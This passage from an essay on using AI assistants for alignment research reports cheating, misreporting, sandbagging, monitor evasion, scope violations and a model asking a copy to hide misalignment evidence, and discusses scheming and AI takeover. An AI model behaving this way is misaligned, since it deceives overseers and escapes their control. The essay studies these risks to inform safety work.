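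*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), a theoretical paper, gives another reason to check. A discovery is by definition missing from the training data. The paper estimates how much is missing with the Good–Turing statistic. If N₁ of the N observations in a sample are of things that occur only once, the next observation has about an N₁/N chance of being something new. For example, if 200 out of 1,000 facts in a sample occur only once, the chance is about 20%.

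The paper then describes discoveries as belonging to a small set of plausible conjectures, with far more falsehoods outside it. It argues that even plausibility does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. If this is right, a model that goes beyond what it has read will produce both, and telling them apart will require a separate check, such as a proof checker in mathematics.

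Mathematics also helps because somebody has usually stated an open problem precisely, in terms that mathematicians already understand. Sceptics say that the models' results so far are mostly counterexamples and other elaborate constructions made from known techniques, which a mathematician with the right background can follow without learning any new concepts. On this view, even a famous problem may be only a new task, though a very difficult one. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, similarly says that AI has mastered finding patterns and is quickly getting better at formal proof, but has no mechanism for coming up with new explanations. This position paper by a Google DeepMind researcher argues from the history of general relativity, not from a trial of current models.

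In a less extreme example from physics, people chose the problem and a model found a simple formula hidden in complicated expressions. A February roundup by Anthropic (2026) describes spotting such patterns as what language models do best, but leaves open whether they would help as much with problems that have less algebraic structure. In alignment, deciding what a reward function should reward would not involve algebra, although finding the right function might.

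### Reward functions and neuroscience

Models have written reward functions that work better than those of human experts, though for a much easier purpose than making an AI care about people. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of a task. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, and a reinforcement learner trained with each one. GPT-4 then used a summary of the results to write better versions. The resulting reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, across 29 simulated environments. One of the learners learned to spin a pen in a simulated hand.

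This was a new task in a known field, and Eureka needed a separate measure of success, such as how fast the robot ran, to identify the best reward function. A measure based on visible behaviour would not solve the problem for a brain-like AGI, since Byrnes expects rewards for visible behaviour to produce schemers.

The agents in the trial by Chen and colleagues did a more recent version of this work. They chose both the objective and the data used to train a language model, and when Chen and colleagues restricted one or the other, the objective mattered more. The agents too could see after each attempt whether the score had gone up.

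Some evidence also suggests that language models could help with the neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested whether models and human experts could tell the real abstract of a recent study from a version altered to give a different outcome. Models picked the real version 81% of the time on average and human experts 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

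In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo and others found that a model with only 124 million parameters matched human experts on this test after training on the neuroscience literature. A model that small can do very little reasoning, so success on the test may come mostly from learning regularities in how experiments turn out.

Even so, a laboratory could save months by using predictions like these to choose the most informative experiments on Byrnes's proposed circuits. But in these tests, people had already thought of the experiment and written down both possible outcomes. An assistant working on social instincts would also need to suggest circuits that nobody had considered.

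### Byrnes's claim about the context window

In his 2026 interview with Liron, Byrnes said that language models struggle more the further they get from anything in books, on the internet, or in the specialised data that companies pay for. He thinks they reach their limit when new ideas build on other new ideas and exist only in the context window (the text a model can take into account at once), not in the weights.

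He imagined spending a year inventing a complicated programming language based on some strange principle, without putting any of it online. He thought Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would probably be worse at using it than he was. He allowed that a language model might come up with an important mathematical concept if existing knowledge was already close to it, but he doubted that the model could then spend months working with the concept and building further ideas on it.

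Small mistakes could be enough to cause this. Suppose a model applies each new concept correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. It will solve a problem that needs 60 such steps only about 5% of the time. If it can test its work after each step and correct nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and it will solve the problem 74% of the time.

People who are more optimistic about language models think that notes, tools and further training can make up for the context window's limits. Liron suggested a program that monitors the model, writes notes and starts a new training run every few days. In a discussion of the interview, someone else imagined a million copies of a model each gathering a week of experience, which developers would use to train the next model.

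Byrnes replied that without testing, mistakes would pile up, as with the AIs in the sealed box, because each round of training would build them into the weights. Some facts about a brain-like AGI, such as how quickly it learns a game, would be easy to test before anyone trained on them. Its motives would be harder to test, especially if it were hiding them.

### Obscure and new programming languages

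Several research groups have tested something close to Byrnes's example. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested language models on 80 short programming problems in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck programs, for example, are written with only eight symbols, which are commands for moving along a memory tape and changing it. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the strange languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with full documentation and up to five rounds of feedback from running the code.

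*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) reports tests of coding agents on four of these languages. The agents could save files and run as many programs as they liked before submitting an answer, which made a very large difference to some models.

| GPT-5.4 on 80 problems | Documentation only | Five rounds of feedback | Agent with files and unlimited test runs |
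|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so the result is strong evidence that tools can make up for much of what a model lacks. Working as an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages. Weaker models gained less from the tools, and Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3%.

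The best agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a working one 13 times as long. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

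A written explanation of the trick hardly helped the weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. But it solved 64 when Sharma and colleagues gave it a small library of Python tools that was based on the better agents' work and contained no solutions. If research on a successor works the same way, a few very capable assistants or people could build tools that make many cheaper assistants useful.

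These tests come closest to the new-architecture grade. The agents had to apply familiar methods to a system with unfamiliar rules, and did so by turning the problem into one they could handle in Python. An assistant might study a brain-like AGI similarly, by recording the critic's estimates and analysing them with ordinary statistics. This would fail if the assistant could not express the important question with any familiar tool.

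The tests were also easier than Byrnes's example, because sorting numbers is a standard exercise in any language and all of these languages are public. In May 2026, GitHub had about 2,000 projects labelled as Brainfuck, compared with more than 680,000 for Python.

Other studies have used practical languages that are rare or new. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating long formulas. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on a set of 100 problems. On another set that depended less on FORM's peculiarities, the best model completed 46.9% of the tasks. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports that an agent that read the documentation and ran code learned Cangjie, a new language, better than a model that was trained further or one that only looked up relevant passages.

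It is hard to be sure that a programming language is new to a model. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages, and acknowledged that nobody outside the companies that trained the models could verify that neither language was in the training data. A private language like the one Byrnes imagined would avoid this problem.

### Concepts that a model has never read about

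*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 documents that experts wrote to contain knowledge the models were very unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of fictional countries and invented programming languages. Without the documents, the one model tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the documents in the context window, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on tasks that involved working out laws from data or simulating a complicated environment. The models often ignored what the documents said.

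This supports Byrnes, especially since the documents averaged only about 10,000 tokens, far less than a year's work on a programming language. But the models are now about a year old, and the test did not let them run programs to check their answers. Better ways of organising the material may not be enough by themselves. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried 12 methods on the same benchmark and found only limited gains over showing the model the whole document.

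Language models have had more encouraging results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules, and people can solve all of the games. The best AI score was about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The higher score suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty with the standard software was in keeping track of information, which developers can improve without a new paradigm. But each game is fairly small, and people can master it without building one new theory on top of another.

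A test of new concepts needs a model that has never read about them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed a series of such models some short Python programs and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, one model had to reverse a code that shifted each letter by five places, and it did so by changing a plus sign to a minus.

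Levine and colleagues say the models improve slowly as they get larger. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and errors in the scanned books made the training less effective. Some later text had also got into the data, since the model had information about the United Nations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a much larger model could do with unfamiliar concepts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. An easier test would be to give such a model a textbook on relativity and see whether it could do the work of a graduate student. An assistant would face a similar task if people had discovered how the successor worked and written it down.

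*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) suggests that models sometimes seem to make a conceptual advance when they are only recognising a famous one. The study gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of scientific explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair contrasted Einstein's account of moving bodies with Lorentz's, which relied on an invisible medium called the aether. The model was right 87% of the time when the explanations used their usual names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced the names with meaningless ones. It still got the Einstein example right every time, because it could recognise the formula.

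The model also did well on two invented cases when the names were meaningful, so it wasn't relying only on its memory of famous discoveries. The study used five cases and a fairly small model, but a similar reliance on meaningful names would be a serious problem in research on the successor, where people would not yet have useful names for what they were seeing. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a more detailed test, in which a model has to find the laws of an unfamiliar physics, formulate them, make predictions and review its own work. Unlike a single score for correct answers, this test could show where the reasoning fails.

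Agents can therefore already do new tasks well when the tasks come with a reliable score or a proof checker, but they are much less reliable when they have to judge for themselves whether an idea has worked. The tests on strange programming languages make it plausible that assistants could apply known methods to a new architecture if they could experiment on it freely, but no trial has yet tested this on anything resembling a brain-like AGI. Nobody has shown that assistants can develop a field whose concepts are new.

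Assistants with these abilities could still build simulations, search the neuroscience literature and run thousands of experiments on the successor. People would have to supply most of the new concepts and decide which results to believe, and faster assistants could not shorten that work.

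## Whether the assistants' alignment research can be trusted

Suppose an assistant reports that its new reward function makes small simulated agents help each other, and recommends the function for the successor. The report could contain an honest error, for example if the assistant only tested worlds in which helping others also benefited the helper. The assistant could also have shaped its work to please its judges, perhaps by running 20 versions of the experiment and reporting only the best result. Or it could be sabotaging the research to give the successor a different goal from the one people intend.

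Independently repeating an experiment exposes many honest errors. To discourage work meant only to please, developers can reward assistants for reporting failures and check claims that reviewers would normally accept. But an assistant trying to sabotage the research could anticipate these precautions and put flaws where the checks are weakest.

An assistant that is aligned in the everyday sense, meaning helpful, polite and obedient, could still make mistakes, flatter researchers or sabotage their work. Its eagerness to help may lead it to tell a researcher what she hopes to hear. A saboteur would probably be polite and obedient too, since people would otherwise stop using it. Alignment in the stricter sense, in which the assistant really pursues what people intend, would rule out sabotage and most flattery. But people can't observe this kind of alignment directly, and even a fully aligned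 assistant could be wrong.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, thinks honest mistakes may be a more serious danger than assistants that care mainly about appearing to succeed, because the mistakes are harder to see. An assistant that cares mainly about appearances will show it on easy tasks too, and users will notice. Once developers have fixed that, assistants may try hard to solve difficult alignment problems and still produce wrong solutions that look right to everyone, including the assistants.

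### The chicken-and-egg objection

People want AI to help with alignment because they don't yet know how to align AI. But an AI they haven't aligned doesn't care whether anyone solves the problem. Byrnes calls this the chicken-and-egg problem in *Foom & Doom 1*. He says such an AI will at best care only about impressing people, and at worst will try to deceive and manipulate them.

Even in the better case, where an AI wants only approval, its alignment research would be unreliable, because wrong ideas about alignment often impress people. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers who strongly disagree about what a good plan would look like. Outsiders find it very hard to work out who is right. The AI could give each researcher's supporters a plan in that researcher's style.

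The objection is weaker where a program can check the work, because then even an AI that only wants approval has to get the answer right.

Byrnes directs the objection at next-paradigm AI, and he agrees that current language models are mostly not scheming. So a supporter of the plan can reply that current models are aligned well enough to start with.

### Whether today's assistants are aligned enough

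Leike, now at Anthropic, makes this reply in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. He had been nervous in early 2025, when the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests. Anthropic then measured its models with automated audits, in which one AI tries to make the model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. Another AI judges the transcript. The models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 did much better than its May models, and fairly simple additions to the training data had removed some kinds of misbehaviour almost entirely.

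Leike concludes that the trustworthy automated researcher he has long proposed is now close. He expects people to be able to understand its work, because they do alignment research themselves.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". But *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* says that this is not good enough for an automated alignment researcher, and that one clever idea would not be enough to fill the gaps in the field. It calls for methods that can use more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions, including in systems of very many agents.

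Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 was much worse than the audits suggest. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that they often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped before finishing. He once asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately admitted that it hadn't.

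He also found that a second copy of the model was an unreliable reviewer. Persuasive reports sometimes fooled it even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs in which the model cheated could look better than honest ones while achieving less. On work that was very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, the models seemed to barely try.

Greenblatt blames training that rewards apparent success when graders can't easily measure actual success. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. The problem is a milder version of the one Byrnes describes, since the model has no secret plan but has still learned to make its work look successful.

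The audits and Greenblatt's experience are compatible. The audits tested for shocking behaviour in short scenarios, while Greenblatt was giving models long, difficult projects with few automatic checks. He admits his use is unusual and probably makes these faults more common. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he expects similar faults to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. Much of the research on a brain-like successor would involve such tasks.

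Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers. He suggests working around them by making more parts of alignment research measurable, or by having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. His argument that people can follow the work is weaker for a brain-like successor, because researchers who have spent their careers on language models may be no better than the assistant at judging a theory about the hypothalamus.

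### How honest assistants could produce a false safety assessment

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that assistants could mislead people disastrously even without scheming. They consider a form of bootstrapping in which each AI agent works with people to produce an overall safety assessment of the next agent, which is an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, developers put the new agent to work, and it helps assess the one after it.

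Bowkis and colleagues consider how the plan could fail if the research contains errors that nobody has noticed, leading people to believe the next agent is safe. They set aside the possibilities that the first agent is a saboteur and that nobody finds a way to align the next one. In the second of these cases, people would at least know that they had failed.

A task is called "crisp" if it has a clear standard of success, like proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down a rule for it. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, so asking more people won't help much.

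Deciding what an experiment shows about alignment is often a task of this kind. Developers can't release a possibly dangerous AI to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models with deliberate flaws. Someone then has to judge how well this evidence applies to the real AI.

Human researchers make errors of judgement too. Physicists widely accepted the aether in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after experiments and Einstein's theory. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone discovered the error.

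Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in research done by AIs to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might give a test for scheming a filename that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Assistants could produce so much work that people have to review it in a hurry, and they may eventually make arguments using concepts that people can't follow. If assistants invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

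Recent models already make many of the more obvious kinds of errors. The paper cites developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%.

### Errors that several studies share

A safety assessment can also be wrong when the studies behind it have no obvious flaws. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Together they look very reassuring, but if all ten rely on the same false theory of how language models behave, they may all be wrong at once.

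The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that there are five arguments for the successor's safety, any one of which would be enough if it were right. Each has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that they are all wrong is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 0.03%. Now add a 10% chance of a shared error that defeats all five. The chance that they all fail becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003,

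or about 10%, which is over 300 times as high. Five more independent arguments would barely change this figure, because they would share the same error. Halving the chance of the shared error would halve it.

Checking the arguments one at a time might not reveal that they share an error. If each of the five had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the shared error accounted for half of that, the chance that all five fail would be about 10%. A reviewer who knew exactly how reliable each argument was, but assumed that they were independent, would be far too confident that at least one was right.

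The assistants might all wrongly assume that a brain-like successor generalises from its training as language models do. They might never question this, since language models are the kind of AI they have read most about. Human researchers could make the same assumption for the same reason.

A reader commenting on Leike's essay argued that shared errors are especially likely if one company's model does most of the research. Human science can correct itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The reader added that checking only the difficult judgements wouldn't be enough, because even routine work involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot. Using models from several companies might help, but developers train them on much of the same text, and similar human reviewers may approve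 their work.

### The remedies the paper proposes

Bowkis and colleagues think assistants must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, not that people should give up on them. They see two main ways to train assistants to do this.

One way to train assistants for alignment research that people can't grade is to train them on related tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over. An assistant might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope of learning to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it will only learn to predict the results of flawed tests. People also can't measure directly whether the skill has carried over, because they can't grade the harder task.

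The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to one step that a person can check. This works best when the claim is a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment depends on many uncertain, overlapping pieces of evidence. If the assessment is split into smaller questions, current methods have no good way to combine the answers, and some of those questions would still require difficult judgements.

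To test either approach, researchers need hard questions with known answers. The paper suggests using tasks that experts can check and other people can't, or research projects that people finished after the assistant's training data ended. One team could also have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI assistants, tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar proposal, in which AI safety researchers would review faulty work without knowing about the faults. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its original form, but that something like it may be worth trying.

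Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. They would score the agent on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People would then have less to read and fewer overlapping results to combine. But the score would also reward the agent for preserving any error that ran through all the original research.

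### Judging the work and the process behind it

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He points out that people can judge research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. Most judgements combine the two. Someone who can't check an engineer's calculations for a bridge can still ask how she trained and whether her earlier bridges stayed up.

AI help can extend direct checking, but Carlsmith doesn't know how far. He doubts that it would enable online crowdworkers to judge new work in string theory. To judge the process that produces the research, researchers can study how an assistant behaves on tasks they can check, and use this to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. They can also try to understand what happens inside the network. If the assistant isn't scheming, Carlsmith thinks that careful study of its behaviour could be extremely powerful even without much insight into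 the network.

He would start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and use the results to improve how people judge the rest. For example, assistants could run thousands of trials to find out which kinds of debate expose a planted error, or whether a model that is honest about easy questions stays honest about hard ones.

Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies here too, since somebody still has to judge whether results on planted errors carry over to errors nobody knows about. That judgement is fuzzy and may be the most important one. But Carlsmith's approach would still be useful even if it only reduced what people had to take on trust. If a debate method missed half of the planted errors, that would be a clear warning, though finding them all would be less certain reassurance.

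Scheming would make the assistants' research harder to trust. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might do excellent work in other sciences and poor work on alignment, so success elsewhere would be less reassuring. It might also hold back good ideas (sandbagging), and reviewing its papers wouldn't reveal what it left out. He sees three possible ways around this problem: scheming may not arise in the assistants people want to use, people may detect or prevent it, or they may get good research from a schemer anyway. He finds the last quite scary and thinks it would probably require people to be very good at judging the research itself.

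### Evidence from 2026

Judging assistants by their behaviour requires accurate tests, and several results from 2026 show how hard accurate testing is.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested using the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

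OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, since this suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones too. METR published its findings under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review them, but said the review had not changed its conclusions.

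METR also warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. As an invented example, suppose that after a round of training there is a 50% chance that the developers have fixed a model's dishonesty, a 40% chance that it is still openly dishonest, and a 10% chance that it has learned to hide its dishonesty. A fixed model would pass a set of tests 95% of the time, an openly dishonest one 10% of the time, and one that hides its dishonesty 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is fixed rises from 50% to about 79%, but the chance that it is hiding its dishonesty also rises, from 10% to about 15%. Both rise because the tests are good at finding open dishonesty but can hardly distinguish a fixed model from one that hides its dishonesty.

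GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did show fewer faults in the company's tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In a test OpenAI designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

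AISI got the opposite ranking in a different test. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra completed an attack outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently if it detected that the exercises were simulated. Even so, someone who had seen only one of these tests would have predicted the wrong ranking in the other. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement about indirect evidence.

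Researchers can also judge the process behind a model's work by reading its written reasoning, but this has become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations without getting caught, it succeeded. It also sometimes evaded the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade detection. The results therefore show that Astra can evade detection, but not that it is inclined to. Still, if monitors miss more misbehaviour, a drop in flags is weaker evidence that behaviour has improved.

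The same distinction matters for underperformance on safety research. *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag*, a 2025 Anthropic study that Bowkis and colleagues cite, again concerns what models can do. The best evidence about what they do without instructions is Greenblatt's, and it points to a lack of effort. He thinks this harms safety research more than other AI research, because more safety research is hard to check. A developer who sees weak safety work from an assistant may therefore struggle to tell whether it can't do better, isn't trying or is deliberately holding back.

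Later in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and in some did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also exceeded its authority without asking. It was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

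OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour is evidence that a company can catch a dishonest assistant and refuse to release it. But a company in a hurry to study a dangerous successor might be more tempted to use such a model internally. OpenAI plans to correct the fault with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If the deceptive behaviour stops, the company will still have to find out whether the training has made the model more honest or only better at passing the tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now includes guidance on whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

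### Whether a good record carries over to the successor

Suppose an assistant does 300 research projects on language models, and people check every one without finding a serious misreport. If the true rate of misreports were 1%, and the checks always caught them, a clean record would be unlikely:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 1%. But if the checks caught only one misreport in 20, the same record would be compatible with a rate of 20%. So the record is most informative about the work that people can check best.

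Some of this should carry over to research on a brain-like successor. An assistant that accurately reports how many experiments it ran and which ones failed is answering the same sort of question, with the same weights, whether the experiments concern a language model or a reward-driven planner. People could also check many of these reports automatically against the computer's records.

The assistant's judgement about what the experiments mean is less likely to carry over to the successor. It may have learned from past studies which tests predict a language model's later behaviour, but those studies would not show which tests work on an AI that learns from reward and keeps learning after the test. An assistant used to models with fixed weights could honestly report that the successor was unable to do something, but the report could be wrong a week later because the successor had kept learning.

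People could build a more relevant record before the successor exists. They could train small reinforcement learners with known goals, hide the goals from the assistant, and see how often it identifies them and how confident it is when it is wrong. They could also keep some learners running after the assistant reports its findings, to check whether its predictions still hold. These learners would be much simpler than a brain-like AGI, but a failure on them would be informative. If several different assistants failed on the same learners, that would also be evidence of a shared error.

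One version's track record also may not carry over to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its actions than the model before it, even though both were language models from the same company. Developers would therefore have to test each new version before relying on its research.

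## The two handoffs: from people to assistants, and from assistants to the successor

Even an assistant with an excellent record may eventually produce more research than people can check. If people use its conclusions anyway, they let its judgement replace some of their own, and this is the handoff to the assistants. The handoff to the successor may come later, if a brain-like successor becomes more capable than the people and assistants overseeing it and somebody still relies on its work or gives it money, computers or authority.

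### What people give up

In the handoff to the assistants, people stop deciding for themselves whether research is sound. For example, they might accept an assistant's verdict that a reward function is safe to try, without following the argument. They can still refuse to build the successor. They may lose that power too in the handoff to the successor, because an AI that outthinks its overseers could keep them from switching it off.

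Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when an AI could do them great harm if it chose to. They hand off decisions when the AI decides in practice, even if a person formally approves. In his example of the second kind, a child king has a trusted vizier, and anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. A research director who approves whatever the assistants recommend has handed off decisions in the same way.

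A reader added the case of a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings. This fits the handoff to the assistants, since their research could determine what people decide about the successor even if the assistants had no formal power. Another reader found the idea of handing off trust hard to define. A company's employees could destroy it by acting together, but this reader would not say the board had handed trust to them. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight remains, and whether power lies with one AI or many competing ones.

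The handoffs also differ in what people can undo. *Handoff*, a reference entry last edited in August 2026, lists this among the main ways such arrangements vary.

| | Handoff to the assistants | Handoff to the successor |
|---|---|---|
| What people give up | Their own check on research judgements | Oversight by anyone able to follow the AI's plans |
| What they can undo | Any conclusion that nobody has acted on | A trial on isolated computers |
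| What they cannot undo | The publication of an algorithm, or the release of a successor on the strength of a wrong conclusion | The spread of copies outside their control |

Undoing the handoff to the assistants would be slow even where it is possible. People who had not followed a year of automated research might need months to work out which conclusions to withdraw. If the assistants were scheming, people might not get the chance to undo the handoff. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt and a colleague write that recovery is more likely if the AIs are fairly weak, but they do not consider recovery a promising hope.

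The handoff to the successor could happen without anyone deciding on it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes suggests that superintelligence may arrive while its developers are still testing and exploring the new kind of AI. If it could already escape and take over, they would have handed trust to it, in Kokotajlo's sense, while still thinking of it as an experiment. The same could happen with language models. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible AI company, reports a prediction that companies will keep scaling up their AIs until people are too slow to follow what is happening.

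### When people could stop checking the assistants

The Redwood essay sets three conditions for deferring to AIs. The AIs must not be scheming, must be competent and wise even at work nobody can check, and must really try to do that work well. The essay recommends deferring to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed, roughly that of top human experts, because less capable AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. These AIs would also be fast enough, since they might run more than 30 times as fast as people.

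The initial AIs could be imperfect as long as they were aligned and wise enough to make the next generation more so, because the process could then correct itself. The essay calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". According to the essay, something like this basin probably exists, but it is unclear how hard it would be to reach. The essay's rough estimate is that the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a good start and about a month's lead over competitors.

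A change of architecture could make that lead far too short. The essay compares the effort needed to stay in the basin with the effort needed to make the AIs more capable. Suppose that making the successor superintelligent takes 30 person-years of work (the top of Byrnes's range) and keeping it aligned takes 3,000. The safety work is then 100 times as large as the capabilities work. The assistants could do both very quickly, but a competitor who skipped the safety work would finish long before they did. The assistants would have to gain time in some other way, such as by helping to negotiate an agreement.

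It is also unclear whether language models could ever meet the conditions for full deference. The essay's tentative view is that the AIs would not need to learn new things as efficiently as the best human experts do. If they did, an AI that met the requirement might quickly become vastly superhuman by learning from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Byrnes expects the successor, but not language models, to learn this efficiently. If the requirement holds and he is right, the first AI fit for a full handoff might be the successor itself, and there would be no trusted assistant to help align it.

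People could still defer on some tasks and check others. Checking a random sample would preserve some of their understanding, but the sample would have to be large to catch rare errors. Suppose the assistants make 1,000 research judgements and ten are seriously wrong. If people recheck 2% of the judgements and recognise every error they see, they have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten. They would have to recheck about 21% for a 90% chance.

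Some people want AIs to take over much more than research. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting the research organisation Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people. The blogger would first require strong evidence against scheming, stable preferences, a good record on smaller decisions such as running a company, and a period in which people make the important decisions in consultation with AIs. The blogger also wants AIs whose values change in response to good arguments. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an AI's values may change with further thought after they are tested.

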